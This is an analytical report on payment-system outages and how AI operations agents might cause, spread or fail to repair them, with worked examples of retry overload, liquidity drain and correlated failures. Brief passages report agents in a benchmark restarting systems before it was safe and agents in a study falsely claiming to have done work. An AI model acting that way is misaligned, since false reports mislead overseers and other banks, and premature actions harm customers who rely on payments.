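During the Bank of England's outage, staff had identified the cause by 07:32 but did not begin releasing payments until 14:10. One of the defects had restarted the settlement of urgent payments without anyone asking for it, so staff no longer trusted the balances. They estimated that checking every account would take 60 to 90 minutes. The check took 165 minutes, partly because they had to write and test seven database queries that day.

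The Bank also had a backup system, MIRS, which takes up to two and a half hours to start. If staff had ordered the switch at 07:32, banks might have been able to make payments again by about 10:00 instead of 15:15. But the Bank had built MIRS for a complete loss of RTGS and had never considered using it when the balances were in doubt. Staff also feared making errors when switching back in the middle of the week. Deloitte concluded that repairing RTGS was the right decision, but acknowledged that an early switch could have reduced the immediate harm.

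ASX knew within minutes which step had failed, but it took 47 hours to find out why. It had the 16:30 deadline extended to 17:30 and then to 18:00. Engineers found a possible workaround at 18:31, half an hour too late, and still had to test it. ASX waited 28 hours before seeking more outside help, and the right specialist was not available until about 41 hours after the failure. The Reserve Bank of Australia criticised ASX for not asking sooner.

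The ECB hesitated over failover in October 2020, as it would again in 2025. T2's predecessor was down for about 11 hours, according to Central Banking's *Eurozone’s RTGS system suffers major outage*. Staff spent almost six of those hours trying to recover it in the same region before deciding to move it to another region, BTW Media reports.

| Outage | Trigger | Duration | What lengthened it |
|---|---|---|---|
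| Fedwire, 2021 | Maintenance job at the wrong time | About 2½ hours | Not public |
| Bank of England, 2014 | Deleting a member exposed defects | About 9 hours | Checking balances |
| T2, 2025 | Storage hardware | About 8 hours, from ESMA's start time | Wrong diagnosis and late failover |
| ASX, 2024 | Removing a user exposed a defect | One business day late | Slow diagnosis |

Three of the four outages followed a change or a maintenance action, although at the Bank of England and ASX the defects were older than the changes that exposed them. Smaller failures at T2 also followed changes. Writzl's *Operational matters* (2025) reports that in January 2025 data loaded in preparation for the Danish krone stopped T2 from moving to the next business day, so it opened more than an hour late. PYMNTS's *Europe's Central Bank Suffers 2 Payments Outages in 1 Week* reports that a software update caused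 two brief outages in June and July 2026. These cases show that routine changes can stop settlement, but they are too few and too selectively chosen to show how often.

The operators don't mention AI agents in their accounts, so we can only infer what effect one might have had. An agent could have drafted the Bank of England's seven queries in minutes, and it might have found ASX's memory error sooner. But an agent that restarted RTGS at 07:32, as soon as it knew the cause, would have skipped the work that made the restart safe. Agents in Incident-Arena often made this kind of mistake.

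### How much still settled

The operators recovered most of the delayed business by extending their hours or rescheduling settlement. The Bank of England closed RTGS at 20:00 instead of 16:20 and settled every payment that banks had submitted. The total was 142,759 payments worth £289.3 billion, about normal for a Monday. ASX moved Friday's batch to Monday, when it settled two days' trades together in 38 minutes. That was the first time it had rescheduled a full batch of share trades, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Out-of-cycle assessment of ASX Clear Pty Ltd and ASX Settlement Pty Ltd* (2025).

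On the day of the T2 outage, banks kept adding payments to the queue while an emergency channel handled "very critical payments", as Metrobank Wealth Insights' *ECB fixes outage in multi-trillion-euro payment system* reports. The operator postponed the main T2S deadline from 16:00 to 22:00, according to The TRADE's *European trade settlement outage resolved after incident reverberates through market on Thursday*. It closed T2 and T2S by midnight.

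Many people and firms needed their payments at a particular time. In a Law Society survey after the Bank of England's outage, 30 per cent of respondents said house sales had not completed until the next day or later. Deloitte estimated from this that about 700 sales were delayed overnight, though the survey had only 157 responses and was not representative. Compensation totalled only £4,056.89, for nine claims. The T2 outage delayed salaries and welfare payments. According to ESMA, it also caused more securities trades to fail, and missing money and securities disrupted settlement in other currencies into the following day.

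The outages at Fedwire, the Bank of England and T2 count as systemic failures for the hours they lasted. A fault at the operator reaches every participant at once, rather than spreading from bank to bank. An agent with authority over a shared settlement system could therefore cause a systemic failure much more directly than an agent at one bank. A bank's duplicate pension file, by comparison, would normally cause only spillover.

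The operators recovered well partly because enough of the day was left. Alistair Milne, a finance professor at Loughborough, told Reuters that if the T2 outage had lasted into Friday, banks would have had to decide whether to credit customers with money that had not arrived. There may soon be less time to recover, because the European Commission has proposed that from 11 October 2027 securities trades should settle one business day after they are made, instead of two. PostTrade 360's *T2 and T2S outage made for scare over FMI resilience* asks whether a similar outage would then leave enough time to avoid widespread harm to customers.

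## Why can a payment network stay down after a fault at peak load is repaired?

In most of the outages described so far, service returned once staff had repaired the fault and checked the records. In an overloaded network, however, payments can keep failing even after staff have reversed the bad change and every machine works again. Engineers call this a metastable failure, an overload that sustains itself after its trigger is gone.

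*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes the pattern using failures at Facebook. A trigger briefly overloads a system that was busy but handling its load, and a feedback loop then keeps it overloaded after the trigger is gone.

The most common loop comes from retries. A bank's software sends a payment request, waits, say, three seconds for an answer, and sends the request again if none arrives. This normally recovers payments lost to a brief glitch. In an overloaded network, though, the first request is often still in a queue, so the network has two requests for one payment. It may process the first after the bank's software has stopped waiting for it, which wastes the work. The extra load delays other requests, so more of them time out and trigger more retries.

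Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because control engineers, health-care researchers and others have long known about similar problems.

### 8,000 payments a second

Suppose a payment network can handle 10,000 payment attempts a second, and demand at lunchtime on a payday is 8,000 payments a second. Nearly all succeed the first time. At 12:30 an agent takes 40 per cent of the servers out of service to change a setting, which cuts capacity to 6,000 attempts a second. Requests begin to time out, and banks' software tries each payment up to three times. Ten minutes later all the servers are back and capacity is 10,000 again.

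Suppose also that an overloaded network wastes half its capacity on requests that have already timed out, so only 5,000 payments a second succeed. Let f be the chance that any one attempt fails. A payment fails altogether only if all three attempts fail, so

8,000 × (1 − f³) = 5,000,

which makes f about 0.72. The average payment then needs 1 + f + f² attempts, and the load is

8,000 × (1 + 0.72 + 0.52) ≈ 17,900 attempts a second.

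That is far above the capacity of 10,000, so the overload continues and 3,000 payments fail every second. Demand and capacity are the same as at 12:29, when the network was working. Without retries, the load would be 8,000 attempts a second, and the network would clear the queue with its spare capacity and recover.

Whether the network recovers depends on how much of its capacity it wastes while overloaded. If it wasted only a tenth, 9,000 payments a second could succeed. That is more than the number of new payments arriving, so the network would recover even with retries. In this example, the network stays down if it wastes more than about a fifth of its capacity.

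Whether the network recovers by itself also depends on the time of day. If the agent made the same change when demand was 5,000 payments a second, the network would have enough useful capacity to recover. Under these assumptions, it can recover at any demand below about 5,700 payments a second.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) derives a more cautious limit that holds however bad the overload becomes. The limit is normal capacity divided by the most that the feedback loop can multiply the load, and by a second factor if overload also slows the machines. Three attempts can at most triple the load, so the limit here is 10,000 / 3, or about 3,300 payments a second. Staying below it at a peak of 8,000 would take a capacity of 24,000. Most operators consider that much idle equipment too expensive and accept the risk.

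### Nine seconds or ten

Huang and colleagues reproduced a retry failure on a small database with three copies of its data. A client program sent it about 6,200 requests a second, waited three seconds for each answer and retried up to four times. The researchers then briefly removed most of the main server's processing power.

| Processing power removed | For how long | Requests a second | Result |
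|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Never recovered |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that never recovered, attempts rose to about 20,000 a second, while successful requests fell by 90 per cent, to about 600 a second. The researchers saw no recovery in the several minutes they kept watching after full processing power was restored. The example's assumption that half the work is useless looks low by comparison, though a test database is very different from a national payment system.

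The one-second difference favours agents because an agent, or even a simple script, can sometimes diagnose and reverse a bad change in nine seconds, which no engineer could do. Once the loop has taken hold, however, reversing the change is no longer enough to restore the network.

Huang and colleagues also searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 22 probable metastable failures at 11 organisations, none of them a bank. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Engineers' errors, such as faulty configurations, and existing software bugs together accounted for around 45 per cent of the triggers. The outages lasted from an hour and a half to three days. One of them, at AWS in December 2021, disrupted payment systems among many other services. The pattern recurs, but its frequency is hard to estimate from these reports because companies mainly publish reports on their worst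 outages.

### Which repairs work?

An agent that finds the network overloaded would probably restart servers, add capacity, switch to another site or resubmit the failed payments. The table shows how many payment attempts there would be after several repairs in the lunchtime example if the overload continued. When that number is below capacity, the overload cannot last.

| Repair | Attempts a second | Capacity | Result |
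|---|---|---|---|
| Restart servers in turn, a tenth at a time | 18,700 | 9,000 | Stays down |
| Switch to a second site of the same size | 17,900 | 10,000 | Stays down |
| Add a fifth more capacity | 16,200 | 12,000 | Stays down |
| Add half as much capacity again | 12,400 | 15,000 | Recovers |
| Allow two attempts instead of three | 12,900 | 10,000 | Stays down |
| Turn away three payments in ten | 9,500 | 10,000 | Recovers |
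| Stop all retries | 8,000 | 10,000 | Recovers |

Restarting servers in turn makes the overload worse because each restart removes some capacity. Restarting them all at once clears the queues, which can help if staff hold back traffic until the servers are ready. After a load test at Twitter on a busy day, the share of successful requests kept falling until engineers cut the load to more than 20 per cent below its pre-peak level, and it stayed below Twitter's target until they restarted the service. In the lunchtime example, a restart with no limit on traffic would expose the restarted servers to the same flood of attempts.

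Switching to a second site has the same problem, because the retries follow the payments there. The switch itself can also fail. Barclays (2025), in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, reported that a database error in November 2023 forced a payment system over to its recovery site, which did not automatically start processing live payments.

Extra capacity brings the network back only if there is enough of it and it is added at the bottleneck. An agent that added a fifth more capacity and saw no improvement might reasonably conclude that capacity was not the problem, when it needed to add more than two-fifths. If a bank instead doubles the capacity of its own gateway, it can send more payment attempts into a network that is already overloaded.

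Resubmitting failed payments adds to the load and may duplicate payments. Barclays reported that delays between two of its internal systems caused both duplicate and failed payments in November 2023.

Turning payments away was the most common remedy in the incidents that Huang and colleagues studied. This can be brief, because retries stop once requests stop timing out, and the network can then gradually readmit everyone. But turning away too few payments doesn't work. Rejecting one in five would still leave 12,600 attempts a second, enough to keep the network down. Engineers often don't know how many payments to turn away. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes working this out in advance, with queueing models and simulations that predict when a service is vulnerable.

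An agent could run such a calculation quickly, but it would need authority to refuse thousands of payments a second, which a bank may hesitate to grant. Someone would also have to decide whose payments to refuse. An agent that mistakes the initial fault for the reason the network is still down would not look for this remedy.

### When 40 banks each do the sensible thing

Suppose 40 banks share the overloaded network, and each sends 200 payments a second. If every bank tries each payment up to three times, about 62 per cent of payments get through. If one bank stops retrying, only 28 per cent of its payments get through, because the other banks' retries keep the total load almost the same. A bank that cares about its customers will therefore keep retrying.

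An AI agent might even retry more, because a bank that alone makes five attempts per payment gets about 80 per cent of its payments through. If all 40 banks do the same, the load rises to about 28,000 attempts a second and each bank's success rate falls back to 62 per cent. The network recovers and all their payments succeed if all 40 stop retrying.

An agent instructed to get its bank's payments through would correctly find that retries help, and its results would get worse if it stopped retrying. It cannot tell from its own bank's data that the banks would do better if they all slowed down together. The network's operator can tell, because it sees the whole load, and it can make every bank slow down at once by enforcing rate limits.

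### India's UPI, April 2025

Something similar happened to India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money between bank accounts within seconds. In March 2025 it carried nearly 600 million payments a day, according to Business Standard, or about 6,800 a second on average. On 12 April, users began reporting failures at about 11:26, according to Outlook Business' *From GPay to Paytm*. The disruption lasted nearly five hours, the longest in years, according to Kapronasia's *UPI outages in early 2025 indicate need for tighter controls and monitoring*.

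UPI's operator, the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), blamed a function called "Check Transaction", which banks use to find out whether a payment has gone through. Checking is the safe response to a payment in doubt, but BOOM's *UPI Faced a Crash This Weekend* explains that some banks sent repeated checks without waiting for replies, and included older payments. The requests formed a backlog that slowed the whole system.

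Status checks can quickly outnumber payments. Suppose a network handles 8,000 payments a second and one in ten is in doubt. If banks check each payment in doubt every five seconds for two minutes, they make 24 checks per payment, or 19,200 checks a second. With three checks per payment, they would make only 2,400 a second.

NPCI asked the bank mainly responsible to stop using the function temporarily, which is a form of turning away load. At the end of April it told banks to wait 90 seconds before their first check, as IANS's *NPCI directs banks to limit ‘check transaction’ API usage* reports. It also limited them to three checks per payment within two hours, according to the Free Press Journal's *NPCI Asks Banks To Monitor API Requests Sent To UPI* (2025). An industry participant quoted in Business Standard's *UPI outages* (2025) said nobody had enforced the earlier limits "since the ecosystem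 works with trusted partners".

The public accounts don't show whether this was a metastable failure. If the banks checked repeatedly because UPI had already slowed down, their checks formed a feedback loop. But if they would have sent as many checks on a normal day, the checks were only the trigger, and the overload would have ended when they stopped. *UPI outages* (Kawale, 2025) reports that UPI had also failed on 26 March, 31 March and 2 April, so it may already have been fragile.

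Either way, a few banks' automatic requests disrupted payments for customers of many others. That is close to a systemic failure, although NPCI described the trouble that day as "partial" declines. No account mentions AI agents, and ordinary software sent these requests without one. But an agent told to trace its bank's missing payments could easily send the same requests.

### Visa Europe, June 2018

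Visa's European network had enough capacity during its failure on Friday 1 June 2018, but could not use it properly. According to Computer Weekly's *Visa reveals rare datacentre switch fault as root cause*, Visa ran two data centres, each able to process all its European transactions. A switch, a device that directs network traffic, partly failed at the main site. Because the failure was only partial, the backup switch did not take over, and Visa was slow to move the work to the second site. Messages also built up at the second site, according to Visa's letter to the Treasury Committee, which Tech Monitor quotes. Visa admitted that it had no software to detect this kind of partial failure automatically.

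Finextra's *Visa says 5.2m payments failed during 10 hour outage* reports that the disruption lasted from 14:35 to 00:45 and that about 5.2 million of 51.2 million transactions failed to process properly. FinanceFeeds' *Visa hires external party to conduct review of latest system failure* reports that Visa had largely resolved it by 20:15, which probably explains why Britain's Payment Systems Regulator gives a duration of about six hours. The regulator counted 2.4 million failed transactions in the United Kingdom. Confusion at the tills led some shops to stop accepting all cards, which extended the harm to users of networks that were working.

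About half of the failed transactions went through on a second attempt, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Visa’s UK Network Outage*. Retrying helped, probably because much of the network was still working. A bank or an agent outside Visa could not easily have told this outage from one like UPI's, where repeated requests caused the damage, because both appear as a rising share of failures and slow replies.

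Visa's failure does not fit the metastable pattern well either, because the damaged switch kept causing problems for hours, but it is better evidence about failover. An agent at Visa might have noticed that failures were concentrated at one site and disconnected it. However, the standard failover procedure depended on the mechanism that the faulty switch was blocking. A Visa executive said in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2019) that the company had since moved its European authorisations to its global platform.

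### Barclays, 31 January 2025

The Barclays outage fell on a Friday that was both a payday for many people and the deadline for British self-assessment tax returns, as Payment Expert's *Treasury Committee turns attention to IT after Barclays payday outage* (2025) notes. At about 09:48, an operating system fault began to slow the bank's mainframe, and the slowdown worsened through the day.

Barclays told the Treasury Committee that 5 per cent of attempts to log in to its app and website failed that day. Of the customers who logged in, 17 per cent tried to make a payment, and 56 per cent of those attempts failed. So of every 1,000 login attempts, about 160 led to an attempted payment, and about 90 of those payments failed. A dashboard of successful logins would have shown a minor problem while most online payments were failing. Debit cards and cash machines mostly kept working.

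Calls to Barclays tripled, and customers gave up waiting about five times as often as usual. The bank expected to pay between £5 million and £7.5 million for distress and inconvenience. It received a software fix from the mainframe's supplier on 21 February, three weeks after the outage.

The timing made the outage more harmful to customers, but Barclays did not say that heavy demand caused or prolonged it. Its letter describes a software fault and no retry loop, so the outage is weak evidence for metastable failure. The return of failures in the morning would, however, fit a problem that depended on load. Barclays had its app and website back online by 01:30 on Saturday, when few people were using them. Logins and payments began failing again at 08:00, as customers woke up and tried again, and the problem was not largely resolved until midday. An agent that tested the app and website at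 01:30 would have found them working and might have closed the alert.

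## How does a fault at one bank reach others?

The Barclays outage mainly hurt Barclays' own customers and the people they were trying to pay. A fault does wider damage only if it leaves other banks with a problem of their own, which can happen in four ways.

| Route | How it works | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed transactions | Payments to and from the faulty bank are late | Payments between other banks continue |
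| Trapped liquidity | The faulty bank takes in money but cannot send any, so other banks run short | Spare reserves and central bank loans |
| Shared suppliers | A company that serves several banks fails, and they all lose the service at once | Another way of doing the work |
| Loss of confidence | Banks or customers hold back money because they do not know who is in trouble | Quick and reliable information |

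### JPMorgan Chase, 16 November 2026

An outage at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank by assets, delayed transactions on 16 November 2026. Users began reporting errors at about 11:30 Eastern time, according to *JPMorgan-Panne löst Bankenstörung in den USA aus!* (Hammer, 2026). Some could not reach their accounts or complete payments. IBTimes UK's *US Bank Outages* reports that JPMorgan blamed a "software bug in on-premise hardware systems" and said transactions were posting normally by about 18:30.

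According to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*, an FBI official told Fox Business that the trouble came from a software release that JPMorgan had rolled out earlier that day and that affected some of its systems. This explanation is more specific than the first but compatible with it, since a new release can contain a bug. Neither explanation mentions an AI agent or establishes whether the release was a rushed security patch.

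Customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo and U.S. Bank also reported delays. Many complaints reached Downdetector, a website that collects users' reports without verifying them. A Wells Fargo customer waiting for money from a Chase account could easily have thought the fault was at Wells Fargo. U.S. Bank said the fault had not directly affected its systems but warned that some payments might be late if sent through Zelle, a person-to-person payment network owned by several large banks. Zelle said it was working normally.

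JPMorgan spokesman Joe Evangelisti said other banks saw slow transactions "only to the extent that they were a party to a transaction with us", according to Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers*. He also said the problem was not systemic, the Lithuanian news site tv3.lt reports.

On the public evidence, he was right under the definition used here, which excludes delays in dealing with the bank at fault. All the known delays involved JPMorgan, so this was spillover.

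The CPMI's broader definition of systemic risk is harder to apply. It would cover a case in which another bank missed a payment because money it expected from JPMorgan did not arrive in time. None of the banks that commented described this, but a bank has little reason to disclose it. Payment records would show whether it happened.

The OCC's phrase "isolated incident" may refer to the cause of the outage rather than its reach, since Jonathan Gould, who heads the agency, also said it had spoken to "the other banks that were affected". The OCC planned to verify what the banks had told it and look for other shortcomings, according to an unnamed source in Khaleej Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026).

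### How a bank that cannot send drains the others

Banks rely heavily on the payments they receive to fund the payments they send. Their intraday liquidity, the money they have available during the day to send payments, therefore depends on other banks' systems as well as their own.

Suppose Bank A pays Bank B, B pays Bank C, and C pays A, each at £100 million an hour. Each starts with £150 million. Normally their balances don't change, because each receives as much as it sends. At 09:00 a fault stops A from sending payments, but A can still receive them. An operations agent could cause this by wrongly holding all of A's outgoing payments.

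| Time | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | £150m | £150m | £150m |
| 10:30 | £300m | £0 | £150m |
| 12:00 | £450m | £0 | £0 |

B runs out of money after an hour and a half. C still has all its money at that point, but B can no longer pay it, so C runs out after three hours. By noon A holds all £450 million. B and C have working systems and have made no bad loans, yet neither can pay anyone. C would have trouble finding the cause, because the payments it is missing were due from B, and the fault is at A.

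Workarounds at A slow this down. If A's staff can send half its payments by hand, B lasts until noon and C until 15:00.

The central bank can keep B and C paying as usual by lending B £100 million an hour from 10:30. By 17:00 it has lent £650 million, and A's balance has reached £950 million. Lending works well here because A still holds the money it owes B. When A recovers and sends the overdue £800 million, B can repay the loan and is back to £150 million.

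C could also stop paying A. It would then have £300 million at 10:30 and could lend some of it to B, so money would keep moving between B and C. But A's customers would not receive their payments, and C would first have to realise that A was the problem.

### Bank of New York, November 1985

A software fault at the Bank of New York, now part of BNY, led to what was then the largest loan the Federal Reserve had ever made through its discount window, its standing facility for lending to banks. The bank was one of four that handled most trades in US government bonds for the big Wall Street brokers. When it received bonds from the seller's side, money automatically left its account at the New York Fed, and when it passed the bonds on to the buyer's side, money came in.

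On 20 November 1985 the bank processed a record number of transfers. Its recently installed software had a flaw that made it fail at 32,000 transactions, a number it reached that day, and the failure damaged the database of accounts and transactions. The next day the bank kept receiving and paying for bonds that it could not pass on. Ennis and Price (2015), in *Discount Window Lending*, reconstruct how its overdraft grew:

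| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 November, about 11:30 | The New York Fed learns of a software problem, but not how serious it is |
| 14:15 | The overdraft passes $20 billion |
| 20:30 | It is nearly $30 billion, and the bank is processing a trickle of trades |
| 22 November, 02:15 | The Fed closes its payment system, hours late, and lends $22.6 billion overnight |
| 11:00 | The bank has overdrawn by another $2 billion |
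| Later that day | The bank fixes the fault and repays the Fed |

The loan was one and a half times the bank's total assets. The bank secured it with its own assets and its customers' bonds. It had also miscalculated its position, so it overdrew by another $1 billion that night.

Money flowed out of the Bank of New York, whereas it piles up at Bank A in the example. Because the Fed provided credit, the sellers still got paid and the shortage stayed at one bank. Paul Volcker, the Fed's chairman, told Congress that without that credit, other banks would have run short of cash and needed loans themselves.

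Some evidence supports his view. On the second day, the Fed stopped accepting bonds for the bank's account for about an hour and a half. According to the New York Fed's president, some other firms then became less willing or able to transfer bonds among themselves. But the interruption was short, so it shows little about what a full day without credit would have done.

Ennis and Price are less sure that the Fed should have stepped in. Firms that contract with a clearing bank could demand a lower price if it is unreliable, or move to another bank. If they expect the Fed to lend whenever a computer fails, they have less reason to do either, and the bank has less reason to pay for testing and backup sites. The Bank of New York paid 7.5 per cent interest on the main loan, below the market rate. In May 1986 the Federal Reserve Board announced a policy for exceptionally large loans caused by computer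 breakdowns.

The same argument applies to agents. A bank that expects a loan to cover an agent's mistake may spend too little on preventing one.

### A simulated outage at a large bank

*Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2022), a study by three New York Fed economists, estimates how far a shortage could spread today if a cyberattack prevented one of the five most active American banks from sending payments. The same method would apply if an AI agent's mistake stopped the payments instead.

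Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee explain the method in an earlier draft (2020). They used Fedwire payments from 2018 and banks' reserves, the money banks hold in accounts at the Fed. For each day of the year, they deleted every payment one of the five banks had sent, left all other payments in place, and recalculated each bank's end-of-day reserves. They counted a bank as "impaired" if its reserves fell more than two standard deviations below their average over the previous 30 days.

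In the published version, an outage at one of the five banks impairs 31 per cent of the network on average. In the draft, the figure was 38 per cent when measured by the banks' assets, but only 6 per cent of institutions were impaired, because the effect fell mainly on other large banks. Other numbers in the draft may also have changed before publication.

A bank can count as "impaired" and still be able to pay. Suppose a bank usually ends the day with $10 billion, with a standard deviation of $0.5 billion. It counts as impaired at $8.9 billion, although it could still send billions of dollars of payments. The 31 per cent figure therefore measures how widely an unusual shortage would spread, and is a poor guide to how many banks would stop paying.

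The draft comes closer to answering that question by extending the outage to five days. By the fifth day, an average of 37 per cent of institutions have a negative balance. The amount needed to return impaired banks to their thresholds grows from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion on the fifth.

The simulation includes no help from the central bank, so its shortfalls are best read as an estimate of how much the Fed might have to lend. That amount appears to be very large. The first day's shortfall is more than five times the Bank of New York's loan, before adjusting for inflation.

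The simulation's assumption that the faulty bank sends no payments all day is also pessimistic. JPMorgan's outage slowed transactions for about seven hours, and public reports do not suggest that all its payments stopped.

American banks also have more money relative to the payments they send than the banks in the three-bank example, each of which would send more than five times its opening balance in an eight-hour day. In 2018, Fedwire carried about $2.8 trillion a day, or 1.2 to 1.6 times banks' total reserves, which fell from about $2.3 trillion to $1.8 trillion over the year. An average bank would therefore take much longer to run out, but these totals don't show how long the banks with the smallest reserves would last.

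The damage also depends on the date. In the draft, an outage on the worst day for each bank did 63 per cent more damage than one on an average day. An attacker might choose that day. Accidents may also be more common on bad days, because high volumes can themselves trigger a fault, as they did at the Bank of New York and on Mizuho's donation accounts.

### A real attack on a shared supplier

*The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2023) examines how banks coped when a cyberattack cut off their usual way of sending payments. The attack forced a technology company to take its systems offline for several days. More than 50 American banks and other institutions relied on the company to send Fedwire payments. The study does not name the company or give the dates of the attack.

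The two economists had a confidential list of the company's users, along with records of payments, reserves and borrowing. They calculated how each day's payments differed from those a week earlier, then compared that change between the company's users and other banks paying the same recipients. This helps separate the attack's effect from anything else that affected all banks that day.

On the first day, the attack reduced the payments that users sent by an estimated 33 per cent in number and 46 per cent in value. Users normally sent only 0.7 per cent of Fedwire's total value, so the attack disrupted

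0.46 × 0.7% ≈ 0.32%

of the total. A simple comparison with the same day a week earlier shows a larger fall, 72 per cent by value, which would be about 0.5 per cent of the total. Either way, Fedwire as a whole kept working.

If users had found no other way to send payments, the whole 0.7 per cent would have been missing. They switched to slower methods, such as entering payments on a website or phoning the Fed, which usually accepted only three payments per call. Staff needed authorisation in advance, and many users struggled with the change. The share of users sending at least one payment fell from 93 per cent on a normal day to 74 per cent on the first day of the attack. Those that could send gave priority to larger payments later in the day, which increased the total value sent.

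Money built up at the users, much as it does at Bank A, because they could still receive payments. Their reserves rose by 16 per cent relative to those of other banks. Banks that usually received a lot of money from the users ran short. Small banks with low reserves became slightly more likely to borrow from the Fed. Some larger banks borrowed in the market, and the largest drew on their reserves.

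The Fed helped by lending and by keeping Fedwire open into the evening. The late hours reduced the first-day drop in the value of users' payments from 51 to 46 per cent. The effect of the lending is harder to judge, because the study shows which banks borrowed but not what would have happened if the Fed had refused.

Kotidis and Schreft conclude that the late hours also helped banks that had run short keep paying others, and so stopped the shortage from spreading further. The evidence for this is weaker. Those banks sent significantly less during normal hours on the first day. When evening payments are included, the estimated fall is about the same size but just misses statistical significance. This is consistent with the late hours having helped, but it does not show that they prevented another round of shortages.

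The published version, Kotidis and Schreft (2025), also reports that large banks performed better, whereas the draft reported that the sending bank's size made no difference.

The attack had a small effect partly because the very largest American banks did not use the company. The five most active banks send nearly half of Fedwire's total value, so each averages just under 10 per cent, about 30 times the share that the attack disrupted. The study is good evidence of how a shortage passes from one bank to another, but it can't show whether the same workarounds would be enough at a bank as large as JPMorgan.

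The failure of a supplier used by larger banks could do far more harm. In their draft, Eisenbach and colleagues simulated the failure of a company that serves several large and medium-sized banks, and 60 per cent of the banking system by assets became impaired.

A supplier can also disrupt banks by sending them bad data. The Clearing House runs a network that handles about half of America's commercial ACH payments, which include wages and bills. On 2 November 2023 a processing error masked customers' names and account numbers in some payment instructions, according to CBS News' *Customers at Bank of America, Wells Fargo and other banks*. The receiving banks' systems were working, but the banks could not tell whom to credit. The error affected less than 1 per cent of America's daily ACH payments, according to Fox Business' *Customers at major US banks hit with deposit delays*, but customers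 of several large banks were still missing their pay the following Monday.

No source attributes either failure to an AI agent. But an operations agent at a supplier could cause a similar failure, and its mistake would reach many banks directly, without spreading from one to another. An AI model that many banks use can also be a shared supplier.

### When banks start to hold back money

Loss of confidence can make a shortage worse, because a bank may stop paying before it has to. Suppose that in the three-bank example, B notices at 09:30 that A has sent nothing, so B keeps its remaining £100 million to protect itself. C then runs out and stops paying at 11:00 instead of noon.

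Eisenbach and colleagues also simulated this kind of hoarding. In their draft, a bank stopped sending payments for the rest of the day once the gap between what it had sent and received exceeded its largest in 2018. Hoarding impaired only slightly more banks, because the banks that held back payments also kept more money. But many more payments went unmade, and in the published version their value can exceed two and a half times America's daily GDP. Counting only the banks with low reserves would miss most of this harm.

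Customers can also lose confidence, and may withdraw money from healthy banks if they can't tell which bank has the problem. But if the faulty bank cannot process withdrawals, its own customers have less reason to rush, because being first in the queue does not help.

American officials seem to have taken this risk seriously after the JPMorgan outage. A source told Khaleej Times that the Treasury and the OCC phoned banks within minutes to check that they had contained the problem and that it was not an attack. They also asked banks to tell customers not to panic.

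Investors showed little sign of losing confidence in JPMorgan in particular. Its shares closed about 2.3 per cent down that day, but shares in Bank of America and Wells Fargo had fallen by similar amounts during trading, according to the Greek news site Madata. Share prices are an imperfect test, because they do not show whether other banks delayed payments to JPMorgan or whether customers moved deposits.

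JPMorgan could reassure people within hours because it could name a cause and say their money was safe. That might be harder after an agent's mistake. In the study of coding failures, agents sometimes claimed to have done things they had not. If an agent falsely reported that it had released a queue of held payments, its bank might tell other banks their money was on the way. Those banks could then send payments expecting money that would not arrive.

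## Could many agents fail at the same time?

In the cases so far, a fault starts in one place and spreads. Agents at many banks could also make the same mistake at the same time without any contact. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has warned that payment agents relying on similar models and signals could act in unison, according to Payment Expert's *IMF argues against AI payments* (2026). The IMF also considers the use of such agents still experimental.

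Suppose a software company sells the same operations agent to 50 banks. The banks' agents could go wrong together in several ways.

| What the banks share | How their agents could fail together |
|---|---|
| A language model | They all misread the same kind of log entry |
| A supplier | An update changes every agent on the same day, or an outage stops them all |
| Instructions | They all follow the same faulty repair guide |
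| Data | A wrong calendar tells them all that today is not a payday |

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) traces how a model passes from its developer, through companies that adapt it, to users such as banks. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how each bank will use it, and the banks may never hear about those weaknesses. Two banks that buy agents from different companies could therefore depend on the same model without realising it.

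### Why more agents do not average out a shared fault

Let p be the probability that an agent fails on a given night, n the number of agents, and ρ the correlation between any two agents' failures. The correlation is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail or succeed together. On average a share p of the agents fails, whatever the correlation. The variance of that share is

p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

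As n grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero, but ρ stays where it is. With p at 1 per cent, the standard deviation in percentage points is:

| Number of agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| 500 | 0.4 | 5.5 |
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 5.5 |

The difference is much larger on the worst nights. If 50 agents each fail on 1% of nights, independently of one another, ten or more will fail together on about one night in 14 billion. A correlation of 0.3 could arise if all 50 did the same thing on 30% of nights and acted independently on the others. All 50 would then fail together on 0.3% of nights, or about once a year. Each bank would have no more failures than if the agents were independent, so no bank could detect the danger from its own records.

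There is no known public estimate of ρ for banks' agents, but GPT-6 Astra's results in Incident-Arena offer a hint. Astra repaired an incident three times in a row about 41 per cent of the time. If each run had the same independent 59 per cent chance of success, that figure would have been about 21 per cent (0.59³). This suggests that Astra usually repaired some incidents and usually failed on others. Fifty copies facing one of the difficult incidents would mostly fail together. Some incidents may be hard for every model, in which case using different models would give banks little protection against simultaneous failures.

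### Nagaraj and Lee's theory

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) analyzes mathematically what a shared model could do to a financial system. Nagaraj and Lee work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, but their paper is preliminary and does not represent the Fed's views. They chose the numbers to illustrate the theory rather than estimating them from real banks.

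Each agent's losses can be divided into those from its own mistakes and those from a fault in the shared model. In one example, an agent loses an average of 0.15 units through its own mistakes. The shared fault occurs 3 per cent of the time and makes every agent lose 1 unit, so the average total loss per agent is 0.18 units.

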